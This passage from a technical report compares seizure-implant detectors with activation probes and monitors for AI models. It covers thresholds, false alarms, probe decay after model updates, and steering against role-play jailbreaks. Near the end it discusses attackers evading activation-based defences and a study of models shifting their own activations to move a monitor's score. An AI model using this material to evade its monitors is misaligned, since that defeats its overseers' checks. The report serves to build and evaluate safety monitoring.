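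The capping result is harder to dismiss, because the capped model usually kept answering and redirected the conversation to something harmless. But the result is optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimum values and reported the best one on the same attacks and ability tests they had used to choose it. The attacks told the model to play a character who would comply, and without capping they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting those rates by 60% would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of attacks succeeding.

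The best minimum was close to the average position of the model's normal answers. If normal answers are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below it, so capping must often alter harmless answers. The ability scores still held up, which suggests that most of these needless corrections do little damage. However, four tests can't rule out subtler losses, and the method has not yet been tried on a frontier model.

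PID steering is less of a feedback system than its name suggests. Its developers calculate the vectors layer by layer from averages over training examples, and the vectors then stay fixed while the model is in use, so they don't respond to the current conversation. The controller's contribution is also uncertain, because the same steering method without it reduced toxic output to 0.68% and 1.21% on the two models, with error ranges that overlap those for PID.

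### Feedback during an answer

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, describe a method that does respond to the text the model is writing. Called CLABS, it steers only a limited share of tokens. At each token it measures the error $e_t$, which is how far the activations fall short of a target, in standard deviations. It also keeps a running average of recent errors:

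$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

It then steers that token with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.2, $\kappa_p$ is 0.1, $\kappa_i$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the activations fall two standard deviations short at a single token, the probability of steering rises to 0.44. If they stay that low, it climbs to 0.8. The method therefore intervenes more against a lasting drift than against a brief dip.

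Feedback can also make a system oscillate between overcorrecting and backing off. Eshraghi and colleagues derive limits on $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ that prevent this, but only if activations respond linearly to steering, which in real models they do only approximately. On two models and three target behaviours, CLABS and a simpler version without memory changed behaviour more than other methods that steered the same share of tokens. The advantage was largest when few tokens could be steered. Two judges also compared how well the steered and unsteered models' answers followed instructions. When the goal was to reduce toxicity, CLABS and the simpler version were the only methods steering that share of tokens whose answers both judges consistently preferred to the unsteered model's.

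The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from an experiment in *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) that deliberately made a model more biased. The model was a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. When a feedback controller varied the strength of the intervention, measured bias rose from 1.8 to 16.7, and 7.8% of outputs were corrupted. When the strength was held constant at the controller's average, bias rose only to 3.5, and 20.8% of outputs were corrupted.

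Steering each item at its own average strength from the feedback run still produced a bias of only 8.4, so most of the benefit came from adjusting the strength during generation. This comparison is close to the trial of timing that RNS still lacks. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that control robots. Constant steering made the robots worse at their tasks, while feedback largely preserved their performance. The study covered only a few behaviours.

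### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested intervention in agents. Their detector, which they call a critic, is a small language model that reads the text of an agent's work, not its activations, and predicts whether the task will fail. The problem they found arises after an alarm, so it could affect activation monitors too.

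When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (*rollback*) or left the action in place and added a warning (*append*). Rollback happens only after the agent has acted, so it works in a simulation but not for real actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

The critic's AUROC was 0.94. This is the same ranking score as for the learned seizure detectors, here the chance that the critic scores a random failing case above a random successful one. The results on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, were nevertheless poor:

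| Agent | Critic's AUROC | Success without the critic | Success with the critic (best variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.982 | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 64.0% | 38.5% |

MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points, and the other variants were slightly worse. The critic's AUROC was lowest for this agent, at 0.897, but that can hardly explain the whole loss. Even a perfect AUROC would not have guaranteed a benefit, because it measures only how well the critic ranks cases, not how often the system intervenes at a given threshold or how the agent reacts.

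Vasudev and colleagues traced all the new failures on HotPotQA to interventions in the agent's first two steps, on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly right away. In one run, the agent had already identified the actor a question referred to. After the critic intervened, the agent began searching, and further interventions followed until it ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of tasks with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

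The team also ran a version of the three-way test suggested earlier for steering. Qwen succeeded on 57% of questions with no intervention, 51% when the critic triggered the intervention, and 49% when the intervention happened equally often but at random. Intervening lowered the success rate by several points. The critic's timing gained at most a couple of points over random timing, too few to distinguish from chance in a test this size.

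### When intervention helps

Let $p$ be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention. The *recovery rate*, $r$, is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes. The *disruption rate*, $d$, is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

Intervention helps when $pr > (1-p)d$. Adding $pd$ to both sides gives $p(r+d) > d$, so the condition is

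$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, shows how this works. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is therefore

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} \approx 82\%$$

The failure rate was higher than this, so intervention should help. Out of 100 tasks, it would turn about 10.7 of the 89 failures into successes and about 6.2 of the 11 successes into failures, a net gain of 4.5 successes. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014).

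This is weaker support for the method than it appears. The agent rarely succeeded, so there were few successes to disrupt. The percentages are consistent with 16 successes across three runs of the 50 tasks, with intervention disrupting nine of those successes. With so few cases, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from 33% to 77%, which puts the threshold between about 73% and 87%. The team also tested four variants, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value to 0.056. They describe the gain as directional evidence, which seems fair.

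Within a single pilot, checking the condition is the same as checking whether the success rate went up, because the formula only rearranges the pilot's results. The condition becomes more useful if $r$ and $d$ stay roughly the same when the agent moves to harder or easier tasks, but Vasudev and colleagues warn that they may not.

Still, the formula makes MiniMax's loss easier to understand. If intervention rescued 12% of its failures, the figure the team gives for this agent, it saved about four of every 100 HotPotQA tasks. To produce a net loss of 26, it must have ruined about 30 of the 64 successes, a disruption rate of 47%. The threshold would then be about 80%, far above the actual failure rate of 36%. (The paper's appendix also lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would mean almost no net loss, so those counts can't describe the same results.)

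A better detector can reduce $d$ by leaving successful tasks alone. With perfect prediction, $d$ is zero and the gain reaches its maximum, $pr$, which Vasudev and colleagues estimated at 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Letting the agent complete each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain about 7 to 11 points, because it never interrupts the agent. In practice, the system would need a way to identify the better result, and some actions can't be performed twice.

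### The condition applied to the implant

Applying this condition to the implant is original to this reference. $p$ is the share of detections that would lead to a seizure without stimulation, and $d$ is the share of needless bursts that cause harm as bad as a seizure. As $d$ approaches zero, so does the threshold for $p$. Stimulating is then rational even when a seizure is very unlikely, and most physicians program the device this way.

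Each needless burst has to do almost no harm, because such bursts are so common. The earlier patient had three seizures and 18,000 stimulations a month. If stimulation prevented a quarter of the seizures that would otherwise have occurred, it prevented one a month. It would then do more harm than good if more than one burst in 18,000 provoked a seizure. Nobody has measured the rate at which bursts provoke seizures. The pivotal trial's comparison with sham is reassuring, though, because the stimulation group's total already included any seizures that the bursts provoked.

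The calculation assumes that each burst has its own separate effect. The case for frequent stimulation is stronger if the benefit builds up gradually.

### When the two errors have different costs

The original condition treats a rescued task and a ruined one as equally important. A further extension, also this reference's own, gives them different weights. Let $H$ be the harm avoided when intervention rescues a bad case, and $K$ the cost of disrupting a good one. Intervention is worthwhile when $prH > (1-p)dK$, or

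$$p > \frac{dK}{rH + dK}$$

With the ALFWorld rates, the threshold falls from 82% to 48% if a failure is five times as bad as a disruption, and rises to 96% if a disruption is five times as bad as a failure.

For a monitor that refuses requests, $r$ is roughly its recall and $d$ its false-positive rate, if users don't try again. In the earlier service, 100 requests in a million are harmful and the monitor catches 95% of them. If it wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, refusal is worthwhile when stopping one harmful request matters more than avoiding about five wrongful refusals. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that threshold rises to about 105 wrongful refusals.

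Those figures apply when every false alarm blocks the whole answer for a legitimate user. If most false alarms cause only a short pause, as in GPT-5.6, $K$ is much smaller, and the same probe can be worth using even if it raises far more false alarms.

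## Setting alarm thresholds and rechecking monitors after model updates

The break-even calculation for refusals depends on the monitor's false-positive rate. Developers usually measure that rate once, on stored examples, and then set a fixed threshold. The rate in use may be much higher, because the monitor checks each task many times or because the model or its users have changed since the measurement.

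### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a monitor checks an AI agent before every action, and each check on a harmless task has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$R = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the monitor interrupts 22.6% of harmless tasks that have 5 steps, 40.1% of those with 10 steps and 64.2% of those with 20 steps.

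Errors tend to cluster within a task, as they do within an answer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives bounds that hold however the errors are correlated:

$$p \le R \le \min(1,\ np)$$

Ten checks that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time will interrupt between 5% and 50% of harmless tasks. The figure is 5% if every false alarm falls on a task that triggers all ten checks, and 50% if no task triggers more than one. Testing more individual steps doesn't narrow this range, so the developer has to count how many whole tasks are interrupted.

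If a service can tolerate interrupting 5% of harmless ten-step tasks, its monitor can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.51% per check, assuming the errors are independent. A rate of 0.5% keeps interruptions within the 5% limit however the errors are correlated. But if they are strongly correlated, 0.5% is far stricter than necessary, and the monitor misses attacks it could have caught at a higher rate.

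### How many harmless cases a strict limit needs

The simplest way to set a strict threshold is to run $m$ harmless tasks, note the highest score in each, and put the threshold at the highest of them all. None of those tasks then triggers an alarm, but that may be luck. If the limit is 5%, the threshold is too low only when all $m$ tasks happened to score below the level that 5% of harmless tasks exceed. The probability of that is $0.95^m$. For a limit $\alpha$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$ of breaking it, the developer needs

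$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the minimum numbers are:

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The last row matches the share of live requests that Anthropic's system would have refused in its shadow deployment.

A developer with only the minimum number of harmless cases has to use the highest harmless score as the threshold, which lowers recall. More cases allow a lower threshold under the same limit. Under a 5% limit, Gao had to use the highest score with 69 harmless cases but could use the twelfth-highest with 372, which left 3% of the harmless cases above the threshold.

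The test cases must also be independent and similar to those the monitor will process in use. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case. A physician fitting an implant has few seizures to test it on, and an AI developer often has few real attacks. A strict limit on false alarms can also require more harmless cases than are available.

### Four tests of probes as alarms

Gao tested whether probes that rank cases well also make usable alarms. In each of four settings, Gao set thresholds on separate harmless cases to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and aimed for at least 80% recall. The table gives results for monitors that combined activations with predictions from the text.

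| Setting | What the monitor predicted | AUROC | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Recall at the 5% limit | Recall at the 10% limit | False alarms in testing at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 69 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 372 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 100 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
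| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent's task will fail | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the combined monitors reached 80% recall at either limit. Adding activations still helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, it raised recall from 37.8% to 64.2% on high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% on refusals, although the text-only monitor for high-stakes requests was fairly simple.

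The most striking failure was on AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks where a tool, such as an email reader, returns text containing a malicious instruction. Gao ran each case ten times with a 7-billion-parameter model and read the model's activations just after it received the instruction. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the 5% limit, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once.

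These two results are compatible because a strict threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. A few harmless attempts with extreme scores can push the threshold above the scores of almost all attacks while barely changing the AUROC. Gao also calculated the 0.92 over individual attempts, while the alarm limit applied to whole cases. With only 38 cases, the monitor's true recall could be as high as about 9%, which would still make it a very poor alarm.

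At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases when Gao counted one attempt per case, but 2 of 38 when Gao counted all ten. With ten attempts, the threshold has to be above the highest of several harmless scores in nearly every case. The counts are small, but the formula for repeated checks also predicts a drop.

The false alarm rate on AgentDojo also exceeded the 10% limit. In testing, the monitor that used only activations raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The tasks in the two sets evidently differed, even though they came from the same benchmark and the model had not changed.

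In ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent works in business software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate requires 29, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor never fired. This result could easily be misreported as a false-positive rate of zero.

Developers who choose probes by AUROC may also choose the wrong one. Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach at the 5% limit cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so it isn't a dependable fix. Gao had also seen the test results before trying it.

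Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, and the AgentDojo test had only 38 of the 40 harmful cases Gao had planned. The tests are good evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, but much weaker evidence about how often that happens.

### Guaranteeing an error rate for a whole answer

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, deal with repeated checks by building them into the choice of threshold. They count a harmless answer as one false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any point. If a candidate threshold flags a share $\hat R$ of $n$ harmless answers, they accept it for a limit $\epsilon$ when

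$$\frac{n\hat R + 1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

They then use the most sensitive threshold that passes. For example, with 99 harmless answers and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most four of them.

This rule keeps the false-positive rate below the limit on average, over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can still give a higher rate. This weaker guarantee needs only 19 harmless answers for a 5% limit, compared with 59 for Gao's rule. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

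Both versions kept false alarms within the limits in tests on solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics tests, the monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more elaborate statistical method caught more wrong solutions but flagged them much later.

A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee good recall, which depends on the score. A classifier trained to judge unfinished answers caught nearly all the harmful ones in its test. Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in a different set of conversations. The team also tried using the model's own confidence in the words it writes, which takes almost no compute to measure. With a 30% limit on false alarms, that score caught about half of one model's wrong solutions, whereas a separate checking model caught more than 90%.

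Schirmer and colleagues didn't test activation probes, but their rule would work with a probe's scores. The rule also depends on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold, an assumption that failed in AgentDojo. A developer can use the rule to cap missed attacks instead, but then has to accept whatever false-positive rate results.

### Fitting a probe to where it will work

Developers can train a probe on general data and then adapt it to local examples, much as a physician adjusts an implant to one patient's seizures. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They used probes to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as some requests for medical advice.

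The team trained the probes on conversations invented by GPT-4o, then tested them on material such as medical notes and records of tool use. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. One of its false alarms was a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, which it stopped flagging when the team removed the word "emergency".

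Training the probe further on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used, half of them high-stakes, improved it noticeably. With more local examples, the probe overtook Llama-3.3-70B itself as a monitor. Training on the invented conversations still helped when the team had 256 local examples, much as other people's data helped Merk's movement decoder.

Thirty-two examples is not many, but finding them may be hard. In the earlier service, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to review about 160,000 random requests to find 16 harmful ones. Choosing from requests the probe has already flagged would be much faster, but would leave out the kinds of harm the probe misses.

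Fitting the probe also takes far fewer examples than setting its threshold. The 32 examples included 16 harmless cases, too few to set even a 10% limit under Gao's rule. McKenzie and colleagues measured the improvement by average AUROC on four datasets, so it's unclear how much recall the local examples added at a strict threshold. They also didn't give the competing language models the same local training.

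### What quantization and fine-tuning change

A probe is trained on one version of a model, but developers often change the model afterwards. *Quantization*, for example, stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, with the aim of keeping its behaviour almost the same. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so going from 16 bits to 4 moves each weight to a nearby permitted value. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cuts the memory needed to store them from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5.

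*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples in order to change its behaviour. A cheap and common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights $W$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the correction has about 131,000 learned numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. A developer can keep the correction separate or add it permanently to the weights, which is called merging. *QLoRA* trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantized model.

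### How frozen probes perform after an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Each probe read the last token of a prompt at one of six layers. Across 2,520 tests, Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

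| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

LoRA weights gave nearly identical results whether they were kept separate or merged into the model, because the arithmetic is almost the same. The damage therefore comes from the new training, not from how the service loads the weights. QLoRA did worst, although 4-bit quantization alone did little harm.

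The probes also differed widely in how well they survived:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Large drops | Unusable probes | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
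| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

This second table understates the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the tests involved quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. At least 82% of the personal-information tests after fine-tuning must therefore have shown a large drop. This may be partly because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information. But the refusal probe stayed comparatively stable after training on safety and refusal, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always make the probe for it less accurate.

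The high-stakes probe had a median AUROC loss of only 0.014 but lost nearly 12 points of recall at a strict threshold. A developer who checked only AUROC would have thought the probe was almost unaffected.

The 2,520 tests provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. Duan trained five versions of each probe on overlapping data and tested them on just 21 updated models. The fine-tuning results come from only eight distinct models if each merged model and its unmerged version count as one. The published confidence interval for separate LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats all 720 tests as independent, so it is much too narrow. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to remain convincing, but the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Both original models are small, every probe is linear, and Duan wrote the high-stakes examples from templates.

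Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. For a new type of update, the predictor's ranking of the likely damage had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. It barely improved on such averages for a new model. A predictor like this can help a developer decide which probes to recheck first, but it can't replace rechecking them.

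### Repairing a probe without new labels

The signal usually remains in the activations after fine-tuning. Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 tests. The information had moved to a direction that the old probes didn't measure.

That makes a cheap repair possible. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix $M$ that turns each new list of activations $x'$ back into something close to the old one, $x$:

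$$M x' \approx x$$

The old probe then takes $Mx'$ as input instead of $x'$. Nobody has to decide which prompts are harmful, but the developer must keep the old model or save its activations before the update.

Duan tested this repair on 216 combinations of probe and update. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the method repaired all of the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71, but the actual results were much better. Harmfulness probes, originally at 0.951, returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, and personal-information probes returned to about their original 0.855. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models correctly.

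### Thresholds can fail when rankings survive

Duan measured how well probes ranked prompts, but a service also needs its old threshold to keep working after a model update. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, for a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%. The AUROC stays the same because harmful and harmless scores have moved by the same amount.

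Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found much the same thing in real models. For each of 16 pairs of publicly released models, they trained a probe on the older model, set its threshold for 1% false alarms, and applied the same probe and threshold to the newer one. They tested two of the pairs again with different prompts, making 18 comparisons. False alarms at least doubled in ten of them. The largest increase was in Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%, even though the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

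In one comparison, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the error went the other way. False alarms fell by more than 90%, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The monitor caught about half as many harmful prompts as before, but an operator might see the drop in false alarms as an improvement. All 18 probes would have passed Duan's AUROC criteria.

Most of the increases came from turning a base model, trained only to continue text, into a chat assistant. The old threshold failed in eight of the nine comparisons in a group made up mostly of such changes, but in only three of the nine comparisons between assistant models or stages of their training. A service that replaces one assistant with the next is closer to the second group. But the two groups also used different prompts and formatting, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

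To fix this, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceeded. This brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons where they tested it. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost recall. In the Mistral example with the largest rise, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. A thousand independent prompts are also too few to guarantee a 0.1% limit on false positives.

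A developer who realigns the activations with Duan's repair should still reset the threshold afterwards. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix $M$, and both preserved the AUROC. But the false-positive rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one method, and in 13 of 27 with the other, which allows only rotations.

### Why the studies disagree about rankings

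Duan found large drops in AUROC in nearly half of the fine-tuning tests, whereas Shire and Kim found almost none. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found that probes still worked. Tsatsos trained harmful-request probes on four base models and applied them to chat versions and to *distilled* versions, which had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

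The choice of layer probably explains part of the disagreement. Duan tested six fixed layers, including some that a developer might never use, and the damage was concentrated in certain combinations of layer and probe. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked layers where the probe worked well on the original model, but Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.106 at other layers. The task also matters. Tsatsos's prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set.

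Tsatsos's thresholds did not carry over nearly as well. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. So rankings may often hold after an update, but it would be unwise to assume that a threshold does.

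The probe's confidence is a poor warning that it has stopped working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added artificial noise to the numbers a toxicity classifier takes as input until it did no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence. The paper describes the noise as tiny, about 2% of the signal's length, but under the paper's formula, random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of that length. The experiment shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but not that ordinary updates break one so easily.

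Rerunning stored harmless prompts and counting the alarms is a better check. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim found that this check identified 93.6% of the thresholds that had failed and correctly passed 88.6% of the rest. Duan's AUROC criteria identified 1.9% of the failures.

### Changes in what users ask

Users' requests can also change while the model stays the same, just as a patient's seizures can change while the implant's settings do not. There is little direct evidence on how such changes affect activation probes over time. Anthropic's shadow deployment lasted only a month, and the studies of model updates used fixed sets of prompts.

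The closest evidence comes from classifiers that read text. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built an alarm for changes in a classifier's scores. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and fires when the two distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the changes Leong introduced, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 inputs on average to do so.

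Those changes were easier to spot than most real ones would be, because Leong usually switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When the traffic was more varied, as in a real service, the alarm's own false-positive rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. The alarm also detects only changes in the scores, which may not mean that the classifier has become less accurate.

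Automatically adjusting the threshold to live traffic can make a monitor miss more attacks. One method that Shire and Kim tested keeps the share of flagged requests constant after an update, so the threshold rises when attacks become more common. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, recall in seven comparisons fell from 37–42% before the updates to 20.5–22.9%.

Rerunning stored prompts can help separate the two kinds of change. If the prompts trigger more alarms than before, the model or the monitor has changed, because the prompts have not. If they trigger alarms at the same rate but live alarms have doubled, users' requests have probably changed. Reviewing a sample of the new alarms would then show how many are correct.

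## Where the comparison between implant and model breaks down

A developer can rerun stored prompts to check whether a monitor still works, which a physician can't do with a patient's past seizures. Because of differences like this, some of the implant's lessons apply more strongly to AI monitors and others less.

### What an analogy can support

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and infers a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it shared morphine's narcotic effect too. The curved tails were a good reason to test this guess,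 but only later tests on animals and people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

The entry also describes two conditions that Bartha proposed in 2010. First, the known similarities must have a clear connection to the inferred feature in the familiar system. Second, the new system must have no critical difference that would break this connection. The lesson that short windows respond to isolated spikes meets both conditions, because a probe that averages over a few tokens does the same arithmetic as the implant. The claim that false detections do little harm fails the second condition, because it depends on the effects of the implant's brief burst of current, and a model's refusal has different effects.

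Counting differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely. A difference between implants and monitors can likewise make a lesson from implants apply more strongly to monitors. The published work on these differences doesn't cover seizure implants, so the inferences from implants to monitors are this report's own.

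### Pausing and rerunning a model

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists reasons they are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many inputs as they like and return to the same neurons later. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, add that nerve cells are noisy, so neuroscientists often have to estimate the underlying activity from a single trial. A model's activations can be recorded without that noise.

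A developer can easily run the three-way test of steering proposed earlier, the counterpart of the missing trial of stimulation timing, by giving all three versions the same request and fixing the random choices in text generation. Any difference between their answers then comes from the steering. A patient has each seizure only once, so the pivotal trial had to compare averages across 191 people. The lesson that an intervention needs a control group therefore applies more strongly to AI, because a developer has little excuse for leaving one out.

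The months that physicians spend tuning an implant are a weak guide to how long it takes to tune a monitor for a model's activations, because much of that time is spent waiting for seizures. A developer with labelled examples can try thousands of thresholds on stored scores in minutes.

Developers can rerun a model on stored conversations, but they still need a live trial to measure how users would react to a monitor. If the monitor would have blocked a request that the model answered, the stored conversation can't show how the user would have reworded it.

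Pausing also makes detection latency less important for text, because a service can stop the model or hide its latest words while a slower detector finishes. A seizure, by contrast, continues while the implant collects more signal.

### Irreversible actions by agents

A late burst of current might still shorten a seizure, but an alarm raised after an agent has sent an email or deleted a database with no backup can't undo the action. The implant's lessons about latency therefore matter more for agents than for chatbots.

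Checking each action before it runs would prevent this problem but could be slow. If an agent takes 200 actions and each check takes 10 seconds, the checks add more than half an hour. If the system checks only irreversible actions, and there are five of them, the delay falls to 50 seconds.

Knowing which five to check is difficult. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing, and a web search usually looks harmless, but if the agent puts one of the passwords into the search, it has sent it to an outside company. A monitor has to follow the whole task to catch this, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

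### Users who try to avoid detection

Detecting one seizure doesn't change the pattern of the next, so if the patient's condition and the settings stay the same, recall on stored seizures is a reasonable estimate of recall next month. Recall on stored attacks is likely to overestimate future recall, because attackers can keep changing their requests until one gets through. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, don't treat their good results against standard attacks as proof of security, because they cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attacks designed to defeat activation-based defences succeeded.

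False alarms are easier to predict than misses because few legitimate users try to set off the monitor. The implant is therefore a better guide to a monitor's false alarms than to its misses.

Attackers also make it riskier to publish how a monitor works. NeuroPace can publish how its detection tools work without making seizures harder to detect, but a company that published its probe's weights would let attackers practise evading the probe. Outside researchers may therefore never get a record as detailed as the implant's.

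The model could, in principle, also evade a monitor. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tested this by adapting neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers gave models scores based on their own activations, and made them repeat a fixed sentence so that they couldn't change the score by choosing different words. Three of ten models showed small but significant control. Without written reasoning, they could only raise a monitor's score, never lower it. This is reassuring for now, but developers will need to repeat the test on new models.

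### One monitor for many users

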